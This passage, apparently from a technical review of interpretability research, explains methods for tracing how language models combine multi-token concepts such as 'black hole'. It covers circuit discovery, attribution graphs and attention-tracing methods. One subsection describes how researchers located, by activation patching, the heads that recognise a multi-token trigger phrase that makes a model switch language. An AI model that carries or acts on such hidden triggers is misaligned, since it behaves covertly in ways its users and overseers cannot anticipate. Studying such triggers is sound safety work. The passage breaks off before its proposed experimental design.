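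A head can attend strongly to "black" and still score close to zero if nothing later uses what it copies. Researchers who traced circuits by hand often treated strong attention between two positions as a connection, but Haklay and colleagues point out that it may not have a causal effect on the output. Separate scores for the query, key and value edges also show how a head contributes. Busigin and Pinter found by patching that their three heads affected split words through the values and hardly at all through queries or keys. Position-aware scoring could search for this pattern across every head in a model.

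Finding position-aware circuits requires searching a much larger graph, with about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B for the Mary and John sentences. Yet on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next number should be greater than 41, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every token to use it at one.

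Performance on the same task can depend heavily on the tokenizer. GPT-2 small gets all the prompts right, while Llama-3-8B gets none. Llama-3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so its training data presumably never included a year split into two two-digit tokens.

### What a schema hides

Earlier automatic methods could also track position in principle, but researchers had tried them only in narrow or highly templated settings. When prompts differ in length, the second token may be "war" in one and "Black" in another, so averaging the scores at that position would mix two roles.

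Haklay and colleagues address this with schemas, which divide every prompt into the same ordered list of spans. "War" and "Black Plague" both fill a span labelled "Subject", and the method treats each as a single position. The score of an edge between two spans is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where *D* is the set of prompts and $f_x(e)$ contains all the token-level edges of prompt *x* that run between those spans. A language model can write the schema. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced schemas that led to circuits about as faithful as those from hand-written schemas, provided that it saw which tokens the studied model's output was most sensitive to.

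The inner sum reintroduces cancellation among the tokens that make up a multi-token concept. The value edge from "Black" to "Plague" lies inside the subject span, so the schema merges it with the edges from "Black" to itself and from "Plague" to itself. If their scores are +60, −35 and −20, the merged edge scores 5. Even when nothing cancels, the circuit can show only that the subject span passes information to itself. The average also includes prompts about a "war", which is a single token, so the model has nothing to join.

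The faithfulness test cannot detect this loss because the researchers convert each span-level edge back into all of its token-level edges before running the circuit on a prompt. Every connection between "Black" and "Plague" that belongs to a selected edge stays intact, including any that do nothing. A schema circuit can therefore be perfectly faithful without showing how the model joined the two words.

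The results for years suggest that how a schema groups digits into spans matters. The hand-written schema and the one Claude wrote with the sensitivity information both put the first two digits of the starting year in one span and the last two in another. Without that information, Claude put all four digits in one span. Small circuits from that schema were less faithful, but faithfulness improved with circuit size.

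Researchers studying composition can avoid the problem by choosing phrases with the same number of tokens and giving each token its own position. "Black hole", "small hole" and "black coffee" would work if the tokenizer keeps each word whole. "Neil Young" and "Eiffel Tower" would need separate analyses in a model that splits "Eiffel" into three pieces. Researchers can also trace one prompt at a time, which requires no alignment.

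### Many valid circuits in one small network

Even a circuit that tracks positions may not be the only one that works. In the earlier example, any two of the three heads are enough to form *black hole*, so the model contains three equally small circuits that reproduce the behaviour. A search that stops at the first would report two heads and omit the third, although all three have the same function.

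In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that made no errors.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. On average, about 536 interpretations of each circuit were consistent with its activations. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The researchers counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement.

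Starting from the algorithm did not help. The team took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for values that corresponded to their intermediate steps. A value matched a step only if changing it had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. An intervention can therefore have exactly the effect a hypothesis predicts without distinguishing that hypothesis from a rival.

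As the networks' hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since many of the 85 circuits may differ only by one or two connections that have no effect. Language models also use the same components for many tasks, which may reduce the number of alternative explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a small network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline levelled off after four gates. They accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

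They also consider whether uniqueness matters. If the aim is to predict or control a model, several incompatible explanations may serve equally well. This answer works for someone building a monitor, but not for someone claiming that a particular head carries "black" to "hole", because that claim is about one route rather than another.

### Circuits that only looked specialised

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the copying-task study mentioned earlier for its stable head labels, ran a larger test of whether language models use different circuits for rare and common words. Each prompt contained five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture weighted by natural frequency. Three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

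To find the circuits, the team used ACDC, which patches edges one by one and removes those whose effect on the output falls below a threshold. The results seemed to show specialisation. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words had more edges. Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 27% of a typical circuit's edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions.

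The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

An efficiency near 0% would mean that the edges help only with the words ACDC selected them for, and 100% would mean that they help equally with all words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency among the five models was 81%. In a separate test, the team swapped internal vectors between prompts at the last token. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped vector at least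 94% of the time, even when the prompts came from different bands.

The team calls this pattern phantom specialization, meaning that circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in function. This probably happens because a model has several workable routes and ACDC has to discard some of them, so a small change in the prompts can affect which edges survive. Even when they repeated the search on new samples from the same band, only 21–27% of the largest model's edges appeared all three times. Each circuit still performed about as well on the other samples as on its own.

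The team also extracted 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement, and their band-specific edges transferred at 94–99% efficiency. In one of the five models, the circuits kept a 1.9-point advantage on the band they came from. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger this time, so that part of the first result may be specific to copying.

The one real effect of word frequency was that the models settled on their final prediction later for rare words (after 78–90% of their layers) than for common ones (after 61–72%). The choice of words can therefore change the layer at which an answer becomes readable, even if the circuit does the same job.

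### Could the test have detected a real difference?

Finding interchangeable circuits would mean little if the test always found them. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

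Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention in the last three layers damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, while disabling the MLPs there had the opposite effect. The team ran the full circuit search on those six:

| Comparison | Share of edges in common | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the same rule | 0.789 | 99.9% of accuracy kept |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.211 | Efficiency of −0.056 |

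An efficiency slightly below zero means that edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, but this was an easy case because one rule depended on attention and the other on MLPs. This result does not show that the method would detect two mechanisms that differ by only a few heads in a large pretrained model.

The researchers also say they did not test for specialisation at individual token positions. ACDC, like most methods, made one decision per edge for all positions. If a model used the same edge at one token for rare words and at another for common words, a transferred circuit would keep the edge in both places and appear fully interchangeable. In a supplementary check, the distribution of the edges' effects over positions differed slightly more between bands than between repeated samples. The difference was tiny, but the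 check does not replace a position-aware search.

The copying experiment is also limited for multi-token concepts because it used only single-token words, to separate word frequency from other properties. Tokenizers often split rare words, so the experiment excluded the cases in which the model would first have to join the pieces.

### Keeping an edge or keeping a whole component

Many Circuits, One Mechanism also shows that a common way of testing circuits can make them look much better than they are. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected and corrupts the rest. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge.

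Suppose a head at "hole" passes information about "black" to two MLPs, but only the second combines it with "hole". A search wrongly selects the head's edge to the first MLP and misses its edge to the second. It also selects the edges from both MLPs to the output. The circuit fails edge-level evaluation because the second MLP receives a corrupted version of "black". It passes source-level evaluation because the head keeps all its outgoing edges, including the one the search missed.

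*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures this effect on the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level evaluation raised their accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, making an incomplete set of edges look almost like a working circuit. According to the paper, most circuit studies test whole components, so their accuracy figures may support the choice of components much better than the connections drawn between them. A claim that specific connections compose a concept therefore needs to be tested at the edge level.

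### What a stable core supports

A natural remedy for this instability is to repeat the search and keep what recurs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and report how much it varies. They found that an edge's effect differs widely between prompts, even when they measured it exactly. They also resampled the prompts 100 times and ran the whole search on each sample. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use the same kind of resampling to identify edges with consistent scores.

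Better scoring also helps. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient, which can be misleading if the signal changes unevenly. Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path between two prompts, where the gradient is 10, and stays at 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 5, so EAP-IG gives 1 × 5 = 5. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies each step's change by the gradient at that step and gives 10. CEAP's circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

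The core depends heavily on how strictly researchers define it. In the example with three heads, each head belongs to two of the three minimal circuits, so a core limited to heads found in all the circuits would be empty, while a core of heads found in most of them would include all three. The copying experiment gave a similar result. Edges common to all five conditions reached only 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

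Such a core supports the claim that, for a particular family of prompts, these edges recur when the search is repeated and are together enough to produce the behaviour. Some edges in the core may still be unnecessary, since the model in the example can lose any one of its three heads, and edges outside the core may provide another route. Removing an entire circuit in the copying experiment cut accuracy to almost zero, but this shows only that the model needed at least part of that circuit. A core may also have more than one interpretation, just as each XOR circuit had 536.

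The family of prompts may be narrow. When Wu and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. The lack of overlap does not prove that the model computes agreement differently in each group, since phantom specialization could also produce it. A transfer test between the groups would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, a core found in one set of templates supports claims about those templates only.

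Repeating the search also cannot correct an error that occurs every time. If an edge scores −95 at "black" and +100 at "hole" in every sample, a method that adds the two scores will always leave the edge out, and the resulting core will look stable. To support a claim about how a model composes "black hole", the repeated searches have to score each token separately and test the selected edges themselves.

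## Tracing composition from one position to another

A circuit with tested edges between tokens can show that a head carries information from "black" to "hole", but not what that information is. Attribution graphs give more detail about the content. Researchers build each graph for a single prompt, and it connects features (directions of the kind that sparse autoencoders find) rather than whole heads and MLPs.

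The features usually come from transcoders, which researchers train to reproduce the output of each MLP from a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes the resulting graph, in which the nodes are the token embeddings, the active features and the logit of the predicted token, and each edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and they cannot be inspected as features can. The replacement score is the share of the influence from input to output that avoids error nodes.

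In the simplest version, the strength of an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

$$a_{s \to t} = f_s^\top\, J\, g_t$$

where $f_s$ is the direction that the source feature writes, $g_t$ is the direction that the target feature reads, and *J* describes how the rest of the model carries a small change from one to the other. The effects add up neatly only if *J* is a fixed matrix, so researchers freeze the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt.

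### What frozen attention leaves out

Suppose a graph for "black hole" has an edge from a "black" feature on the first word to an "astronomical object" feature on the second. *J* adds up every route between the two, so the edge would look the same whether one head or forty carried the information. Because the attention weights are constants, the graph also doesn't show why those heads attended to "black".

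Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap made Anthropic's earlier graphs useless for many prompts. For one such prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about visits to Aunt Sally and then has to continue after a second "Aunt". It predicts "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to that prediction, which showed that the model attended to the earlier name but not why it attended there instead of to another word.

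### Expanding the attention score

To explain where a head looks, Kamath and colleagues use the fact that its attention score multiplies the vector at the query position by the vector at the key position. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, write each vector as a sum of features and multiply out the two sums:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\, \big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

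Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $a_i$ is its strength at the query position, $a'_j$ is the strength of feature *j* at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each product pairs a feature at the query position with a feature at the key position. The researchers sort the pairs by size and read off the largest. They call this QK attribution. The method needs adjusting for models with rotary encoding, because their attention scores also depend on the distance between tokens, which the residual stream does not contain.

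The most useful example for multi-token names has an Aunt Mary Sue in place of Aunt Sally. The prompt breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary", and the model predicts "Sue". In the heads responsible, two pairs of features stand out. A "Mary" feature at the second "Mary" matches a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". Separately, a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at the second "Mary" matches the same kind of feature at "Sue". With invented numbers, the contributions to the score might look like this:

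| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after Mary" at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4 | 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 3 |

A single comparison can't produce this table. If the heads made only one, every entry would be a number for its row times a number for its column, so the two entries on one diagonal would have the same product as the two on the other. The zeros make one of those products 0, while the other is 12. Kamath and colleagues likewise found no strong contributions from the cross terms, and concluded that at least two comparisons run independently. They call even this a dramatic simplification, since the heads also have, for example, a general bias towards names of any kind.

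A "token after Mary" feature can exist at "Sue" only if an earlier head has already brought information about "Mary" there. The team traced this earlier step for "Aunt Sally". Many edges ran from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", and most of them connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. Nearly all of the strong edges ran through the same few heads. These heads attended to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature at "Sally" matched a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt", which is also active on words like "Mr."

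This analysis identifies a head that moves information from one part of a name to the next and explains why it does so, which is more than most circuit studies provide. But "last token was Aunt" only records a neighbouring word, and the model can repeat "Sue" without representing who Aunt Mary Sue is. The team also set aside positional information, so the features do not explain how the head would match "Sally" to the right title in a text with several titled names.

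### Finding the head that carried the information

QK attributions explain a head's attention, but a researcher also needs to know which heads matter for a given edge. For two features in adjacent layers, the part of the edge that runs through attention is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{(h)}\, v_s\big)\, A^{(h)}_{t,s}$$

where *h* runs over the heads of the layer between them and $A^{(h)}_{t,s}$ is the weight that head *h* puts on the source position. Each term is the head loading of one head. Suppose a "black" feature has a strength of 2 and the target feature at "hole" has a strength of 1.5. A head that attends to "black" with a weight of 0.9, and whose output matches the target with a value of 0.5, has a loading of 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. Another head may match the target better, at 0.8, but with an attention weight of 0.05 its loading is only 0.12.

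The formula fails when the features are further apart, because a head in one layer can pass information to a head in the next. In a model with 32 heads per layer, information can cross each layer through any of the 32 heads or bypass them all. These 33 options per layer give 35,937 paths across three layers and about 1.5 quadrillion across ten, without counting the different intermediate tokens a path can pass through. Cross-layer transcoders do not help, since their features can still be many layers apart.

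Kamath and colleagues avoid this by having features at every layer. Each edge then ends at the next layer, so it can pass through several heads in parallel but not in sequence. Multi-token transcoders, or autoencoders on the output of every attention layer, would also keep the paths short, but with both methods errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. The team's chosen solution also has a drawback, because edges that run through an MLP are no longer linear and so may describe little beyond the prompt being studied.

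The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University offers an open alternative. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* reports that anyone can now generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B whose nodes include the narrow heads of the Lorsa method. Each head comes with a list of the feature pairs behind its attention. These lists are still necessary because Lorsa narrows only what a head writes. When He and colleagues also shrank the space in which the heads compare queries with keys, performance dropped significantly.

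Sometimes only the choice of heads explains a model's answer. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers drew on features at "banana" that did not clearly explain the difference, but different heads carried those features. One set of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

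The attention heads test the combination of the banana and the color in the question themselves, because their attention scores multiply a feature of one word by a feature of the other. The team had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Some concepts may therefore be combined in the attention scores, and not only in an MLP after attention has gathered the pieces.

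### Interventions and blind spots

To check the Aunt Sally explanation, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt". They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only in those heads' keys. Without the feature, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

That required steering about 3–10% of all the heads in the model, which is a lot for repeating one name. The team suspects self-repair by other heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough. Head loadings therefore describe how much each head contributed on an ordinary run, which may be a poor guide to which heads are necessary.

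Error nodes caused more trouble. One prompt asked when World War II ended and offered three years. The model attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active on "1945". That feature seemed to depend on a feature for 1945 as the end of the war and on "end of World War 2" features in the question. The team could not find out how the model combined these, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The end of World War II is a multi-token concept, so the method failed at the step most relevant to this report.

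QK attributions also explain an attention score, but the head uses the attention weight, which depends on every other score too. If "black" scores 5 and the only other token scores 3, "black" gets 88% of the attention. If the other token scores 7, "black" gets 12%. The method also computes the feature pairs for the other token, including those that lower its score, but a person has to notice which of them matter.

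With 100 active features at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to examine. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that attention may depend on many of these pairs at once, and that the features that determine where a head attends need not be the ones it copies. The largest pairs on a few prompts also do not amount to a general rule. For example, the pairs that Luger and colleagues found for the head that links "776" to "1" did not show that its attention drops off after 1986.

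### Four newer methods compared

Four methods each address part of this problem. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, which takes the competition between positions into account. The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for the part of a head's queries and keys that responds to one chosen feature. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, which follows credit for a prediction back to the input tokens. The method in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept probe instead of an output token.

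| Method | What it traces | What it needs | Main checks | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC++ | Signals that made a head attend to a token | One run of the model | Overlap with circuits found by patching; removal of signals | Names, years and pronouns |
| Contrastive covariance | The part of queries and keys that matches on one feature | Thousands of matched prompts | Small models with a known answer; swaps between tokens | Categories of words; objects in boxes |
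| UNPACK | Paths from the output to the input tokens | One run of the model | Agreement with ablation and with known circuits | Mainly names |
| Concept-targeted attribution | Features that raise a probe's score | Trained transcoders and 10,000 labelled texts per concept | Removal of features | Toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness |

None of these teams traced how a model combines the tokens of a named multi-token concept, and whether their methods could do so depends on the method.

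### ACC++

ACC++ starts with a head that attends from one token to another and asks which earlier components caused it. The method splits the head's query-key matrix into a sum of simple channels by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Channel *k* compares the query vector's component along $u_k$ with the key vector's component along $v_k$. A candidate signal is what one earlier head, MLP or embedding wrote along one channel. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the final attention weight, removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold, and takes the removed candidates as the explanation. The procedure starts with the components that directly affect the answer and repeats for each earlier head it finds.

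Ranking by weight accounts for the competition between tokens for attention, which QK attributions leave the reader to work out. A signal that adds 2 to the scores of "black" and every other token gets no credit, because the weights stay the same. Ranking by weight also produces much smaller graphs. For the sentences about Mary and John in Gemma-2-2B, ACC++ found 215 edges on average, compared with 7,086 for its predecessor, which used a linear stand-in for the weight.

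Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal based on the texts where it was strongest. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions fitted those texts better than random ones, but in the larger Gemma-2-2B only 31% did. This test is lenient, meant to separate signal from noise, and a description that passes may still be vague.

The signals can reveal differences that a list of heads would miss. The label "name mover" is accurate for head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which copies the right name whether it comes first or second, but the head finds the name differently in each case. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9 responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, head 9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

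One example comes close to a multi-token concept. Gemma-2-2B has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the prompt describes Texas without naming it. In the trace, information about "state" moves to "containing" and then affects "Dallas". At the end of the prompt, the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal that makes head 5 in the next layer attend to "Dallas" and move "Austin" from there to the final token. The trace is much more specific about heads than an ordinary attribution graph. But Franco and colleagues don't mention a step where the model represents Texas, and some of the labels, such as "predictable continuations", explain little.

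The main obstacle to tracing composition is that ACC++ does not trace signals back through MLPs. It can identify an MLP as the source of a signal that made a head attend to a token, but not what caused the MLP to write that signal. If an MLP at "hole" combines "black" with "hole", and a later head attends to "hole" as a result, the trace would include the MLP but not show that it combined the two tokens. Franco and colleagues list this as a limitation.

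### Contrastive covariance

Lee and colleagues take a feature they can define and measure how a head's queries and keys vary together when the feature matches and when it doesn't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_{+}^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_{-}^\top\big]$$

The key $k_{+}$ comes from a token that matches the query on the chosen feature, and $k_{-}$ comes from one that doesn't, with everything else held as constant as possible. Whatever the two cases share cancels in the difference. The main directions of the difference give the subspace where the head makes that comparison, and the number of these directions is the number of dimensions the head uses for it.

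The method was first tested on single attention heads trained on a task with two hidden variables, so the right answer was known. It recovered the number of dimensions when the head had enough capacity for both variables. When capacity was too small, the head represented the variables in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them. Heads in real models may well have the same overlap.

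Some attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B pick out the items in a list that belong to one category, such as fruits. Each of the five categories studied took up a single dimension. Swapping this part of the keys between two items moved much, but not all, of the head's attention from one to the other. For questions such as which box the jam is in, the order of the pairs took up two or three dimensions and the identity of the object took up nine or ten. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention. Because the attention score is linear in the query, it can also be split into a share for order, a share for identity and an unexplained remainder.

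The method could suit multi-token concepts because the researcher chooses the contrast. To find what a later head reads from "hole" after "black", a researcher could take the matching key from "black hole" and the other key from "small hole". Adding "black coffee" and "small coffee", as in the earlier comparison of four phrases, would isolate what the head reads about the pair. However, the method would not find a feature that nobody had thought to look for, or show how information about the pair reached the "hole" position.

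### UNPACK

UNPACK gives a prediction a fixed amount of credit and passes it backwards until it reaches the input tokens. The method relies on a similarity between attention heads and MLPs. A head selects among source tokens and adds up their values, while an MLP selects among its neurons and adds up their outputs. UNPACK keeps these selections as they were in the original run. At each component, it divides the credit first among the selected tokens or neurons, then among the earlier components that supplied them.

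At an attention head, the credit splits into separate branches for queries, keys and values, so a path shows which components are connected and how. UNPACK also traces credit through MLPs, where ACC++ stops. In principle, one could trace the credit for an MLP at "hole" back to "black".

The method did fairly well in tests. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, its interaction scores predicted how much damage cutting a component's connections would do, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. The name-copying circuit of GPT-2 small has three known connections, one each through queries, keys and values. UNPACK found the expected kind of head in the expected branch at least 95% of the time, usually among the top three.

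But a component can score highly without mattering for the task. Parts of layer 0 did so on every prompt. Chen and colleagues showed this by changing the sentences so that no name was repeated, which removed the task. Components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 then appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while layer 0 barely changed. A single run takes little compute, but identifying the components that matter for the task still requires a matched prompt such as "small hole".

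UNPACK has a further problem with split words because it always gives a third of a head's credit to each branch. The three heads that Busigin and Pinter identified work almost entirely through values, so most of their credit would go to branches that hardly matter. Chen and colleagues report stable results under other settings, but the circuit they used needs all three branches.

*Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) describes a method that needs even less compute. It reads the attention weights of one run as a graph and keeps a small set of edges that lead to the answer. These edges pass the test if removing them has more effect than removing the same number of random edges. The method is useful for a quick sketch, but removing an edge can have more effect than removing a random one even if the edge plays no part in combining words.

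### Tracing back from a concept probe

All of these methods have difficulty with concepts that the model never outputs, because the methods usually start from an output token. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue with a harmless word such as "removed", and a graph built from that word may include nothing about toxicity. The same problem would arise if a prompt described a black hole but the answer was "event horizon".

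Their method, concept-targeted attribution, builds the graph from the concept itself:

1. **Collect examples.** For each concept, they take 5,000 texts that have it and 5,000 that don't, none longer than 60 tokens, and save the model's vector at the last token after every layer.
2. **Find a direction.** At each layer, they subtract the average vector of the second group from that of the first and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction θ, and the probe's score for a new text is $S = \theta^\top x$.
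3. **Choose a layer.** Since the most accurate layer may only be passing the concept on, they choose the layer where the average score of the positive texts rises most steeply, provided that accuracy there is close to its peak.
4. **Build the graph.** They use cross-layer transcoders and work backwards in the ordinary way, but from the score *S* at the last token instead of from a logit.
5. **Prune it.** They keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the target, and then the edges that account for 95% of the remaining effect.

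To test whether the graph differs from an ordinary one, they built both for the same prompts and removed the features that appeared in only one graph. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
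| Only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the separation is clear because removing the probe's features more than halves the score without changing the next token. For truthfulness, most of the score depends on features that the two graphs share. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph left the probe's score unchanged. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing an output are separate processes, which fits the toxicity results much better than the truthfulness results.

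The graphs are most useful for showing what a probe detects. Two first-layer features carried most of the signal for toxicity, and they respond to slurs and to insults about intelligence. The most informative sentiment feature was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects that a text is a review. One of the truthfulness features responds to place names, presumably because many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country. A probe for *black hole* could likewise depend on a general astronomy feature, and its graph might show this even though its accuracy would not.

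Such a graph could also distinguish the two toy models introduced earlier, which have identical probe curves. Tracing back from "is" after layer 3 would lead to a feature for the whole concept at "hole" in model A, but separately to "black" and "hole" in model B. This assumes that the transcoders have learned a feature for the pair. Otherwise, the combination ends up in an error node.

To apply the procedure to a concept the text never names, one would need suitable comparisons, such as descriptions of black holes against descriptions of neutron stars, and would probably have to read more than the last token. Palit and colleagues also freeze attention in the usual way, so their graphs still don't show which heads carried the information or why. Head loadings would not be easy to add, because cross-layer transcoders bring back the problem of exponentially many paths.

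### A trigger phrase traced by patching

The closest thing to a test on a multi-token unit uses ordinary activation patching. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a trigger phrase of at least eight tokens that makes a model change language. To find out how the model recognises the phrase, the researchers patched vectors and individual heads from runs with the trigger into corrupted runs.

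Information about the phrase reached the last position gradually over layers 3 to 7, with the steepest rise around layers 4 and 5. When heads in layers 3 to 6 were patched one at a time, the strongest accounted for only about 3% of the effect, so no single head was responsible for the trigger. With a scrambled trigger, all 128 heads had effects close to zero, which suggests that the small effects depend on the phrase. Patching heads separately may miss effects that they have only together.

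The heads attended mostly to the later tokens of the trigger. The researchers took this as a hint that the model forms something like a bag of words, a record of which words occurred but not their order, and moves it to the last position. If so, recognising the trigger may be simpler than recognising a concept like "black hole", where word order matters. The trigger is also arbitrary and has no meaning beyond its effect, so names and idioms may work differently.

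### Training models that are easier to trace

When dozens of heads each contribute a little, another option is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training an existing model so that its heads connect far fewer tokens. For every pair of positions, each head gets a gate that is either open or closed:

$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big)$$

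A closed gate removes the connection entirely, whereas ordinary attention leaves a small weight. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target close to the original loss. Whenever the loss is under the target, the penalty on open gates increases.

GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its attention connections and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo with 0.44%. Both models finished within 0.01 of their loss targets, which were 3.50 for GPT-2 (up from 3.48) and 2.29 for OLMo (up from 2.25). OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. On a task that involves copying a letter, explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour took 9 heads instead of 61. Across all the tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens.

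Attribution graphs also became easier to explain. In sparse GPT-2, accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. Since closed connections contribute exactly zero, the computation took minutes per graph instead of hours. When the model had to give the opposite of "large", five heads explained 80% of the link between "large" and the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues could then see that features for both "opposite" and "large" made those five heads attend to "large", much as Kamath and colleagues had found for Haiku.

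They limited the attribution graphs to GPT-2, trained on sequences of 64 tokens, because training transcoders for OLMo was too expensive. They did not test a multi-token concept, although the method seems well suited to one. If only a few connections to "hole" remained, a researcher could patch each one alone and in combination with the others.

A more serious doubt is whether the sparse model still works like the original. Draye and colleagues also trained it to match the original's predictions, which helps preserve the model's behavior but not its mechanism. The extra heads in the original may be redundant, as Draye and colleagues suggest, or the training may have replaced one mechanism with another. Someone who found the heads that join "black" to "hole" in the sparse model would have to repeat the intervention in the original, where many more heads could make up for the change.

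## What a complete account of one concept would have to show

None of the studies described so far follows a concept like "black hole" all the way from its separate words to the model's answer. The design below illustrates what that would take. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are invented.

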